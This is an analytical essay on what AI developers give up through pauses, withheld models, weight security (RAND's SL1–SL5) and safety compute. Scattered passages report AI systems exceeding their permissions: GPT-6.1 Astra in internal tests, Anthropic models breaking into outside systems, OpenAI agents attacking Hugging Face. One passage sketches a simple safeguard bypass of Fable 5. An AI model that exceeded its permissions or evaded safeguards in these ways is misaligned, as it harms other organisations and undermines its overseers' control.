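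An indefinite pause is harder to judge. Häggström supports stopping unilaterally to raise awareness, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome. RogerDearnaley argues against this with illustrative numbers. If a careful developer has an 80 per cent chance of bringing AI about safely and its rivals have 60 per cent, stopping alone lowers humanity's chances. Even if a pause by everyone were perfectly safe, the first company to stop would need at least a 50 per cent chance of persuading the others to join it to avoid lowering those chances. The argument also depends on the developer's estimate of how much safer it is than its rivals, which it has an incentive to exaggerate.

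It is unproven that competition deters Anthropic from an indefinite pause. Amodei rejects one partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead, but also because of AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. Amodei's answer would show whether rivals are the main obstacle or Anthropic would keep building even without them.

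## Withholding or restricting a finished model

A developer that withholds a finished model has already paid to train it and could sell it within weeks. It gives up the income from sales because it fears that some customers would do serious harm with the model or that the model would do harm on its own.

### From cancellation to blocked requests

| Option | What it protects against | What the developer gives up |
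|---|---|---|
| Cancel the release and retire the model | Misuse by customers and harm the model does on its own | All income from the model, and its help with research |
| Use it only inside the company | Misuse by customers | All income from the model |
| Admit selected partners | Misuse by strangers | Most of the income |
| Sell it to everyone but block some requests | The kinds of misuse the developer has foreseen | Customers whose harmless requests it blocks |

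The right option depends on the danger. Admitting only selected partners protects against malicious users, because the developer can choose partners it trusts. It helps much less with a model that exceeds its permissions, since the model could do that on a trusted partner's computers too. Access restrictions can also fail. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most closely guarded model, on the day the company announced it.

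Developers block requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets its own to block some requests that are probably harmless. A user who finds a small gap in the classifier then usually reaches only harmless abilities, but the classifier also refuses some requests from honest customers. The developer also has to know which abilities are dangerous, and Anthropic warned investors that it cannot guarantee it will identify them correctly, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

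### An early Claude in 2022

Anthropic first withheld a model when the company was about a year old and had roughly 50 employees. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, it finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Amodei knew that releasing Claude could make Anthropic rich and famous, but he feared setting off a race to build larger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he kept it in internal safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race he had feared began.

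TIME estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Such a small company is unlikely to have earned that much in three months, so most of the loss would have to come from customers and investors who went to OpenAI and stayed. Anthropic might also have lacked the servers to handle as many users as ChatGPT attracted. Amodei later said he suspected he had made the right choice, though he called it "not totally clear-cut".

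### The Mythos hold

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to Amodei's October post listing the company's costly decisions. iPress.ua's *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, citing a Bloomberg report, says Anthropic's security staff found in tests that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when told to.

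In April Anthropic announced Mythos but gave it only to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies that would use it to find and repair flaws in their software before hackers could exploit them. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reports about 50 members, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. Google was also a member, so at least one of Anthropic's rivals had access to Mythos.

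On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer Mythos-class model. Claude Fable 5, with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used, went to all customers, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to trusted Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. If it had moved those people in February, it might have ended the hold sooner.

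Holding back Mythos gave Glasswing members about six months to repair their software before another developer had a model with similar abilities. Constantin reports that Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

### How much of a lead did Anthropic lose?

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The hold lasted 101 to 128 days, depending on when in February the model was ready. If an ordinary launch would have taken three weeks to prepare, the hold delayed release by 80 to 107 days. That is more than two-fifths of a six-month lead and roughly all of a three-month one, so his description is reasonable if the lead was in fact several months.

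Outsiders disagree about the size of Mythos's lead. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's internal scores to Epoch AI's scale and found that Mythos had moved Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that the comparison means much. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Mythos #3*, guesses that it is meaningful, but points out that earlier Claude models scored worse on this scale than their practical abilities suggested. If that is also true of Mythos, its real lead was larger than its score implies.

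OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April and could sell it for nearly seven weeks before Fable 5 appeared. Fable 5 was then only about three weeks of progress ahead. Anthropic may well have led by several months in February, but by June it had little lead left among models that customers could buy.

### What the Mythos hold cost in revenue

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The third-quarter figures used earlier imply that about $4.7 billion of this came in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. The company therefore had roughly $10 billion in revenue during the 80 to 107 days of net delay.

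The hold cost $1 billion if general access to Mythos would have raised that revenue by 10 per cent, and $5 billion if it would have raised it by 50 per cent. Some customers may also have gone to OpenAI and stayed. Losing 5 per cent of revenue for a year, at the second quarter's rate, would add $2.3 billion to the cost. A reasonable range for the total is therefore $1 billion to $7 billion.

The lower half of the range is more plausible because Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing models, according to iPress.ua, and Mythos was large and expensive to run. Serving Mythos would have taken chips away from other Claude models, so the company would have gained only the difference between what those chips earned running Mythos and what they earned running the other models. If the shortage was severe enough, the gain could have been close to zero.

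Revenue also did not grow faster once a Mythos-class model was on sale. It rose by $6.9 billion in the second quarter, when most customers could use Fable 5 for only a few days, and by $5.2 billion in the third, when they could use it all quarter. But strong competition from OpenAI's Astra could have hidden a large contribution from Fable 5. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with Fable's data retention.

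Anthropic could narrow the range with its sales forecasts from February, its records of chip use and the prices it planned to charge. But it still would not know what would have happened if it had released Mythos without adequate safeguards. A single serious attack using the model could have cost the company more than withholding it did. The government might also have intervened, as it did in June over a much smaller problem.

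### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Department of Commerce placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, effective immediately. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models even inside the United States, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

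The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had gotten the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. thezvi's *AI #173* describes the method as little more than asking the model to fix some code. Officials called Amodei and later complained that he had not taken the matter seriously enough.

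Anthropic tested the findings and reported that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tried could also write the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, but other researchers could check its claims because those models were on sale.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. thezvi had predicted that any fix would damage Fable's ability to code. He was too pessimistic about blocking this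 one method, but right that the fix would make Fable less useful to customers for coding.

A sudden withdrawal could in principle be used to estimate how much a frontier model earns, because the developer does not choose the timing. For a release that adds $5 billion to $20 billion in revenue a year, 18 days off the market would cost about $0.2 billion to $1.0 billion. That is at most 9 per cent of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. Because revenue more than doubled that quarter, the loss cannot be detected in the quarterly figures, though it might be in daily sales.

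Even daily sales figures would be a poor guide to what a longer hold would cost Anthropic. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few depended on it, and they could switch back to Opus 4.8 without leaving Anthropic. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan reports, which reduced what Anthropic's closest rival could gain. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar government measures could seriously harm its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

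### Three restricted releases in the autumn

On 28 September OpenAI halted the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. Vetting customers would not have solved that problem, so withholding the model made more sense than a programme like Glasswing.

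OpenAI still released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and could keep selling the original GPT-6 Astra. It lost only what GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned beyond those two models before a better one replaced it. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was near the top of Epoch AI's rankings by late November. If customers waited about six weeks for it, OpenAI lost $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion over that period.

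Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave only some users access. This could have been a safety measure or an ordinary gradual launch, in which a company adds customers as it adds servers. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how Google chose the first users and what had to happen before it admitted others. The restriction did not stop Google from launching other models. By 18 November it had rolled out four Gemini 4 models in about a month, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

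Amodei's essay of 30 November disclosed another hold on model releases at Anthropic. Scripps News describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes a narrower measure, a delay to some frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. The narrower description fits better with the company's releases of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

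Amodei called the delays to Anthropic's internal and commercial launches "costly". Holding back a release worth $5 billion to $20 billion a year costs $0.4 billion to $1.6 billion a month, but outsiders do not know how many models Anthropic is holding back or when the holds began. The cost will probably rise with time, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models, and Fable 5.2 will be six months old in May 2027. Anthropic can more easily afford a two- or three-month hold than one that leaves it selling old models.

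### Does withholding slow the developer down?

A developer can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. It can also give its researchers the chips that customers would have used. Critics can therefore argue that withholding does little to slow a developer in the race to build more capable AI, and may even help it.

The first point is largely right. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos-class models while the public could not, and the acceleration METR measured suggests that the hold did not stop research. But Anthropic would have used Mythos internally even if it had sold the model, so withholding it did not cause the part of the speed-up that came from internal use.

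The effect of the chips freed by withholding a model is easier to exaggerate. Suppose serving Mythos to customers would have taken a tenth of Anthropic's compute, and the company used that compute for research instead. If research already had 60 per cent, its share would rise to 70 per cent, an increase of one-sixth. Progress would speed up by less than that, because researchers also need time and ideas. Many of the chips probably went to serving older models instead, since customers were already asking for more of those than Anthropic could supply.

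Withholding a model can also protect a technical lead, because competitors who can't buy its answers can't easily train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. According to iPress.ua, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information on how to stop distillation by Chinese companies.

The lost income matters little for research at a company as rich as Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates that by its October prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. A smaller developer that withheld a model for as long might have had to cut its next training run.

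By withholding Mythos, Anthropic therefore gave up part of its market lead, but probably little of its research lead. For the same reason, withholding a model does almost nothing to prevent recursive self-improvement, which is why Anthropic has a separate 14-day wait. A withheld model can also escape or misbehave inside the company, where fewer outsiders can notice. In April, most of what the public knew about Mythos came from Anthropic and a few partners.

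### The charge that holds are marketing

Big Technology asks whether calling a model the most dangerous has become a way of calling it the most powerful, and whether talk of danger hides a shortage of chips. The blog Tech Trenches traces the pattern back to 2019, when OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full. Amodei led the research team behind GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. The blog argues that every new warning from Anthropic in 2026 came around the time of a product launch or a financing event.

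*Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, argues that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it did not know what the model might do, whereas Anthropic had used Mythos to find specific software flaws. Anthropic had demonstrated some of these flaws publicly and persuaded the largest technology and security companies to work on repairs. Those companies, the piece argues, would soon have found out if the danger had been invented. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve also reportedly warned major banks about the model.

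This is good evidence that Mythos was dangerous, but it does not show that danger was Anthropic's only reason for withholding it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expected developers to keep their best models private because of limited compute, economics, competitive advantage and safety. A shortage of chips can explain why Anthropic limited the number of users, but it explains less well why the company chose users for their work on cyber defence when it could have charged a very high price and served whoever would pay.

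The timing proves little, because Anthropic launches models and raises money so often that almost any announcement will come close to one or the other. Tech Trenches admits that it cannot prove anyone planned the dates. Withholding a model can be good publicity and still be a real sacrifice. The publicity would lower the net cost, but probably not by billions of dollars.

### The range of costs, and whether rivals prevent holds

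| Case | Assumed delay | Estimated loss of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos | 80–107 days | $1 billion to $7 billion, or less if chips were scarce |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 6 weeks | $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 18 days | $0.2 billion to $1.0 billion |
| Anthropic's November hold | each month | $0.4 billion to $1.6 billion |

The Mythos figure includes sales lost from customers who left for a year, while the others include only sales lost during the delay. None subtracts the money the developer saved by not running the model, or the cost of lawsuits and repairs it may have avoided.

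The Mythos hold contradicts the claim that competition deterred Anthropic. The company withheld its best model for about four months in a close race, and OpenAI took advantage of the gap. Amodei described the sacrifice only afterwards, but any developer in February would have expected its rivals to release new models by June. The November hold is also evidence against the claim, since Anthropic chose it while Google was releasing one model after another.

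The GPT-6.1 Astra case also contradicts the claim, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's willingness to fall behind competitors. After the attack on Hugging Face, another model that ignored its limits could have hurt the company more, through lawsuits and lost trust, than losing a few weeks of sales. The Fable 5 suspension provides no evidence about deterrence, because Anthropic did not choose it.

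There is no proof that competition shortened any of these holds. Anthropic released Fable 5 less than seven weeks after OpenAI took the lead with GPT-5.5 Pro. Losing the lead may have added to the pressure to release, but Anthropic had also just finished stronger safeguards, which could also explain the timing. An internal plan from before 23 April that set a later release date would be much better evidence that competition shortened the hold.

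## Protecting model weights against well-resourced thieves

A developer that withholds a model controls it only until someone copies the weights. A thief can then run the model without an account, so the developer can't block dangerous requests or cut off access. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, points out that the thief can also undo the training that makes a model refuse. The loss is permanent, because anyone with one copy can make more.

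Running a stolen model is cheap compared with training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimate that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief with suitable chips could generate a billion tokens for less than $5,000.

Theft can also erase a developer's lead, because a rival six months behind would have the leader's model as soon as it copied the weights. The rival would not automatically know how to build the next model, although a strong stolen model could help with the research. That know-how needs its own protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that an employee can give away some techniques in a brief conversation, whereas a frontier model's weights take up terabytes.

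### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting known software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
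| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Central storage, narrow interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, specialised hardware for outside connections, four layers |
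| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

SL4 is meant to defend against operations that an attacker can mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant to defend against the handful of operations that a major power treats as a priority. RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most of these.

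The number of layers matters because RAND assumes that attackers will get past some of them. If each layer independently had a 50 per cent chance of stopping an attack, two layers would stop 75 per cent of attacks, four would stop 94 per cent and eight would stop 99.6 per cent. But real layers are seldom independent. For example, an administrator with broad permissions might get past several at once.

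### What the upper levels demand

At the upper security levels, the first step is to reduce the number of copies of the weights and of people who can access them. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could be secure only if a developer cut the number of authorised people to the "low tens", while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Better software can ease that conflict. With a narrow interface, researchers can run a model or adjust its training without being able to read or copy the weights. At SL4, hardware also limits how fast data can leave the system, even if attackers take over the software.

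Suppose a model's weights occupy two terabytes and a token takes up four bytes. A connection limited to 400 kilobytes a second can carry 100,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a research team. A thief using the whole connection would need 58 days to copy the weights. But a service that sends its customers ten million tokens a second needs a connection 100 times as fast, and the same theft would then take 14 hours. Output limits are therefore much more useful for a model that stays inside the company than for one with millions of users, which may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about them.

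At SL5, developers must isolate the network completely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. It is a draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that consults security staff from AI companies and government. The design puts the weights in "weight enclaves", sealed-off parts of a network with no outside connection. Only tested and digitally signed code may run there. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and staff must use encrypted drives to carry large amounts of data between enclaves.

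The same draft calls for shielded rooms and racks, because equipment leaks radio signals that a spy can read from outside. It also calls for chips that keep the weights encrypted except while computing with them. Staff with unescorted access to the most sensitive areas would need the highest of five clearance levels and have to work in pairs. The company would interview them and their references, monitor their work and restrict what they do after leaving.

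### How close developers are

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It expected some of the measures to take years and need help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. A few believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

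In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers had almost finished SL2 and were working towards a solid SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and that some were far behind. Her estimate was informal and is now a year and a half old, but she was in regular contact with the companies.

The draft standard of March 2026 also treats SL5 as a future goal, which the task force wants developers to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029. Current chips don't meet the requirements. For example, some protections in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor, and chipmakers' commercial security plans don't cover physical attacks. Developers would have to influence chip designs years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure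 a long-distance connection against a state.

### Building costs

There are few good public figures for the cost of SL4 or SL5, so an estimate has to start from the security measures those levels require. It should separate the one-off cost of building secure sites, the yearly cost of running them, and the slowdown in research.

If a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion to build and equip, and shielding, secure entrances and special hardware add 5 per cent, these measures would cost $2 billion. A developer that protected only its most sensitive models might need to secure only a tenth of that capacity, at a cost of $200 million.

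Security work may also delay a data centre's opening. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. The estimate is for delays in getting power, but an idle building loses the same income whatever the cause. A three-month delay for security work would therefore cost about $125 million at a 100-megawatt site and $1.25 billion at a one-gigawatt site. Adding construction costs brings the one-off total to between $0.3 billion and $3.3 billion.

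Adding security to a finished building would probably cost more. The think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers this an especially important time to act because companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate (*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*). Thiergart suggests rewarding secure developers with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. An exemption that let a 100-megawatt site open three months earlier would offset the whole cost of the delay in this example.

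### Running costs and lost sales

The main running costs are guards, monitoring, vetting and security engineers. In August 2026 Anthropic assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Assuming each engineer costs $1 million a year, the total is $150 million a year, plus the value of the products they would otherwise have built.

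Lost revenue could be a larger cost. The draft SL5 standard covers training and internal use, and Thiergart lists as an open question whether a developer could continue to serve a model to customers under SL5 at all. If it couldn't, adopting SL5, the highest security level, would have the same commercial effect as withholding the model. Withholding a release that would add $5 billion to $20 billion in annual revenue costs $0.4 billion to $1.6 billion every 30 days.

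The task force expects this problem to shrink as AI takes over more research. A model that can largely automate AI development may be worth more to a company if the company uses it internally than if it sells it. A developer could then keep its best model in an enclave and sell a weaker one with lighter protection.

### Friction for researchers

Security slows research when staff have to wait for approval, work in a special room or do without convenient tools. If research runs 5 per cent slower, a company loses about 18 days of progress a year (0.05 × 365). At the recent average rate, 18 days of progress is 0.7 points on Epoch AI's index, which is almost as large as the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in September.

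| Slowdown | Progress lost in a year | Revenue lost on a $20 billion release after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | $0.2 billion |
| 5% | 18 days | $1.0 billion |
| 10% | 37 days | $2.0 billion |
| 20% | 73 days | $4.0 billion |

This loss grows over time, unlike the delay from a single pause. A company that works 5 per cent slower is 37 days behind after two years and 55 days behind after three. After about two years and four months, it is six weeks behind, which is the length of Anthropic's postponement.

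How much the new rules slow a project depends on how much of the work requires the weights. If a fifth of the work does and the rules make that part take 25 per cent longer, the whole project takes 5 per cent longer. The same rules can cause a larger percentage delay when researchers use AI to work faster. A two-hour approval adds 5 per cent to a 40-hour task, but 20 per cent once AI has cut the task to ten hours.

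Some of the slowdown affects safety work. Interpretability researchers need direct access to the weights, so under the draft standard they would have to work inside the enclaves. Isolation also makes it harder to spread a training run across several sites. The draft mentions carrying updates between sites on physical drives once a day, but calls this speculative.

Thiergart believes that dividing staff into groups that can't share information, as American intelligence programmes do, would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She argues that government clearances would take too long, that many of the companies' technical staff are not American citizens, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote desert site.

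The task force proposes that developers build the facilities early and tighten the rules later, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer would pay for construction now but avoid most of the friction until it had a model that needed the protection. However, it would have to decide six months before that model existed, and progress may be hard to predict that far ahead. If it decided too late, it would have to stop work on the model or run it with weaker security.

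### Anthropic's security standard and its 2026 work

Anthropic first applied its third-level security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and early limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It aimed them mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, a target that roughly matches SL3.

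About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that the company no longer had to prevent theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. He objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. The narrower standard didn't cover some of the people best placed to steal a model, although insiders are one of the main threats that SL3 is supposed to address.

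Anthropic did much more in 2026. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, it blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of people and programs that could access the weights, ITPro reports. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins partly to "a failure of operational security". Controls on outgoing data hinder both a thief copying weights and a model trying to reach the internet.

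By the end of November, Anthropic had also set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Mathur reports that the company plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithms, and that it is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. RAND's SL5 calls for similarly strict limits on software suppliers.

Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that AI tools were finding flaws on a similar scale across the industry. The number shows that Anthropic searched hard, but not how many serious flaws remain, because one flaw that leads directly to the weights may matter more than 18,000 minor ones.

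The company could estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by having two teams search the same system independently. If one team found 1,000 flaws, the other found 800, and 400 were on both lists, the system would have about 1,000 × 800/400 = 2,000 flaws. Together the teams would have found 1,400, leaving about 600. The true number would be higher if both teams tended to miss the same difficult flaws. Those are also the flaws a state is most likely to use.

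### Why competition both helps and hinders security

Competition gives developers a reason to protect their weights, because a stolen model can help a rival. CBS News reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists threats such as state-backed hackers, disloyal insiders, spies who apply for jobs under false identities, and employees pressured by outsiders to hand over secrets.

Suppose a theft would cost a company $10 billion in lost sales and that the chance of one is 10 per cent a year. Security that cut the chance to 2 per cent would be worth $0.8 billion a year to the company. The 150 engineers and 1 per cent slowdown would together cost $350 million on a $20 billion release, so the company would want this much security even if it cared only about profit.

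At the higher security levels, however, cutting the chance of theft from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent would be worth only another $150 million a year to the company, while a 10 per cent slowdown would cost it $2 billion in the first year. A foreign government might also use stolen weights for espionage or weapons research rather than to win the company's customers, and the company's calculation leaves out most of that harm.

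When competitors are close, a developer's lead is more worth protecting, but each day lost to security checks is also more damaging. Competition is therefore likely to favour security that engineers can add without disturbing researchers over measures that slow everyone down. A monopolist might tolerate more delay, but it would have less reason to fear a thief who wanted to sell a copy of the weights.

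### If rivals' weights are easier to steal

A state that wants a powerful model needs to steal only one. If several developers have equally capable models, it can take the least protected, so one company's expensive security may do little for the public. This argument can be put into numbers:

reduction in risk = (p₀ − p₁) × (1 − r)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of theft from the developer before and after it improves its security, and r is the chance that the thief gets an equally good model elsewhere. Suppose better security cuts the developer's risk from 20 to 2 per cent, and the risks at different companies are independent.

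| Chance of theft elsewhere | Fall in the chance that a thief gets such a model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18 percentage points |
| 20% | 14 percentage points |
| 80% | 4 percentage points |

The argument therefore holds when rivals are careless and equally capable. The benefit of guarding a model may be even smaller than the table suggests, since thieves who fail at one company can try another. The benefit also shrinks as the model ages. If an open-weight model matches a closed one after about four months, as Epoch AI's average suggests, guarding the closed model after that does little to keep its abilities from anyone.

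But a developer with a clear lead has weights that a thief can't find elsewhere, so its security keeps its full value. The company also still has a commercial reason for security, because the theft of its own weights would hurt it even if a rival's were stolen too.

The argument also supports common rules. If two developers each face a 20 per cent risk of theft, the chance that a thief gets at least one model is 36 per cent. It falls to 22 per cent if one developer improves its security and to 4 per cent if both do, so the second developer's improvement reduces the risk more than the first's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allowed for this by making its measures depend partly on what other developers did, but such a clause helps only if one of them acts first.

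Thiergart gives sabotage as another reason to protect weights, even after a rival has caught up. When two countries are close to automating AI research, each has a strong incentive to damage the other's models or data, because a few lost weeks might decide who leads. The isolation that keeps thieves out would also make sabotage harder.

### Costs and verdicts by level

The following estimates are for a developer of roughly Anthropic's size whose next release adds $5 billion to $20 billion in revenue a year. They assume a slowdown of 1 per cent at SL3, 5 per cent at SL4 and 10 per cent at SL5. Yearly running costs are $150 million at SL3, and an assumed $300 million at SL4 and $500 million at SL5. The one-off cost at SL4 is 2 per cent of the data centre's price, with no delay to its opening.

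| Level | One-off cost | First-year total | Did competition deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1–SL2 | Small | Tens of millions of dollars | No sign of it, since these levels make commercial sense |
| SL3 | Small | $0.2 billion to $0.4 billion | Unproven for Anthropic's narrower insider rule |
| SL4 | $0.1 billion to $0.8 billion | $0.6 billion to $2.1 billion | Contradicted for the steps Anthropic has taken, unproven for the rest |
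| SL5 | $0.3 billion to $3.3 billion | $1.3 billion to $5.8 billion | Unproven |

The slowdown is the least certain input. If SL5 slowed research by 20 per cent instead of 10, the upper estimate would rise to $7.8 billion. The totals exclude any sales a developer would lose if it could not serve a protected model to customers.

Anthropic narrowed its insider rule in 2025. That change meets the first three conditions for deterrence only if the company could have met the wider standard in time. The evidence about its motive is mostly the timing of the change. Keeping the wider rule might have delayed Claude Opus 4 while rivals released their own models, but Anthropic may also have concluded that it could not yet stop a determined employee with legitimate access.

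Anthropic's restricted clusters of 2026 are evidence that developers sometimes invest in security despite competitive pressure. The company built them and delayed a training run partly for security, although it had warned investors that such delays could leave it behind.

If SL5 was not yet available, no developer can have given it up because of competition. But competition may be weakening SL5 before anyone adopts it. The task force says it designs its standard to be "sensitive to competitive pressures", and Thiergart rejects strict compartments partly because companies must keep "moving at a competitive pace". Her objection might be right even for a company without rivals, since security that stops research altogether would be of little use.

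## Reserving compute and staff for safety

Anthropic's security work in 2026 took engineers away from its products. Safety research competes for the same people, and for chips that could train or run a better model. A developer decides in each budget how much to spend on this research. It can also run safeguards whenever someone uses a model, and the total compute these take grows with every answer.

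### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike, who had earlier described the three kinds of alignment tax. Ten months later both men had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people.

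According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for extra chips in between, but its leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

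The New Yorker later found that the team had received 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's summary of its investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The figure is second-hand, but it fits what Kahn's sources said.

OpenAI never told the team how it would count the 20 per cent, so it is hard to say exactly how far the company fell short. One source said the promise could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, a low share in the first year did not break the promise, but disbanding the team made the promise very hard to keep.

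### Why the percentages can't be compared

OpenAI moved resources towards safety again in August 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In remarks to Heath that thezvi quotes, Sam Altman said the company had moved a lot of compute to its new monitoring systems and to alignment research. The Deep View reports that researchers moved too. In the quoted remarks, Altman doesn't say how much compute moved or what share safety had before. A shift of 5 per cent of a company's compute could raise safety's share from 1 to 6 per cent or from 15 to 20 per cent.

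OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses compute equal to 20 per cent of the inference compute it monitors. It did not say how much of its total compute that is, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The Superalignment promise was also 20 per cent, but of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount became a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips.

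Suppose a developer spends $40 billion a year on compute, about as much as Anthropic, and its spending has doubled every year. "Twenty per cent for safety" could then mean any of the following:

| What the 20 per cent refers to | Cost this year |
|---|---|
| All the compute the developer now uses | $8 billion |
| Monitoring that covers a quarter of its compute | $2 billion |
| The compute it had three years ago, in every year | $1 billion |
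| The compute it had three years ago, spread over four years | $0.25 billion |

The largest figure is 32 times the smallest. The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 per cent raises the same problem. If it is a share of all the compute OpenAI had in early 2024, and that amount had doubled since the promise, the team received the equivalent of 2 to 4 per cent of the 2023 amount.

### Keeping a reserve

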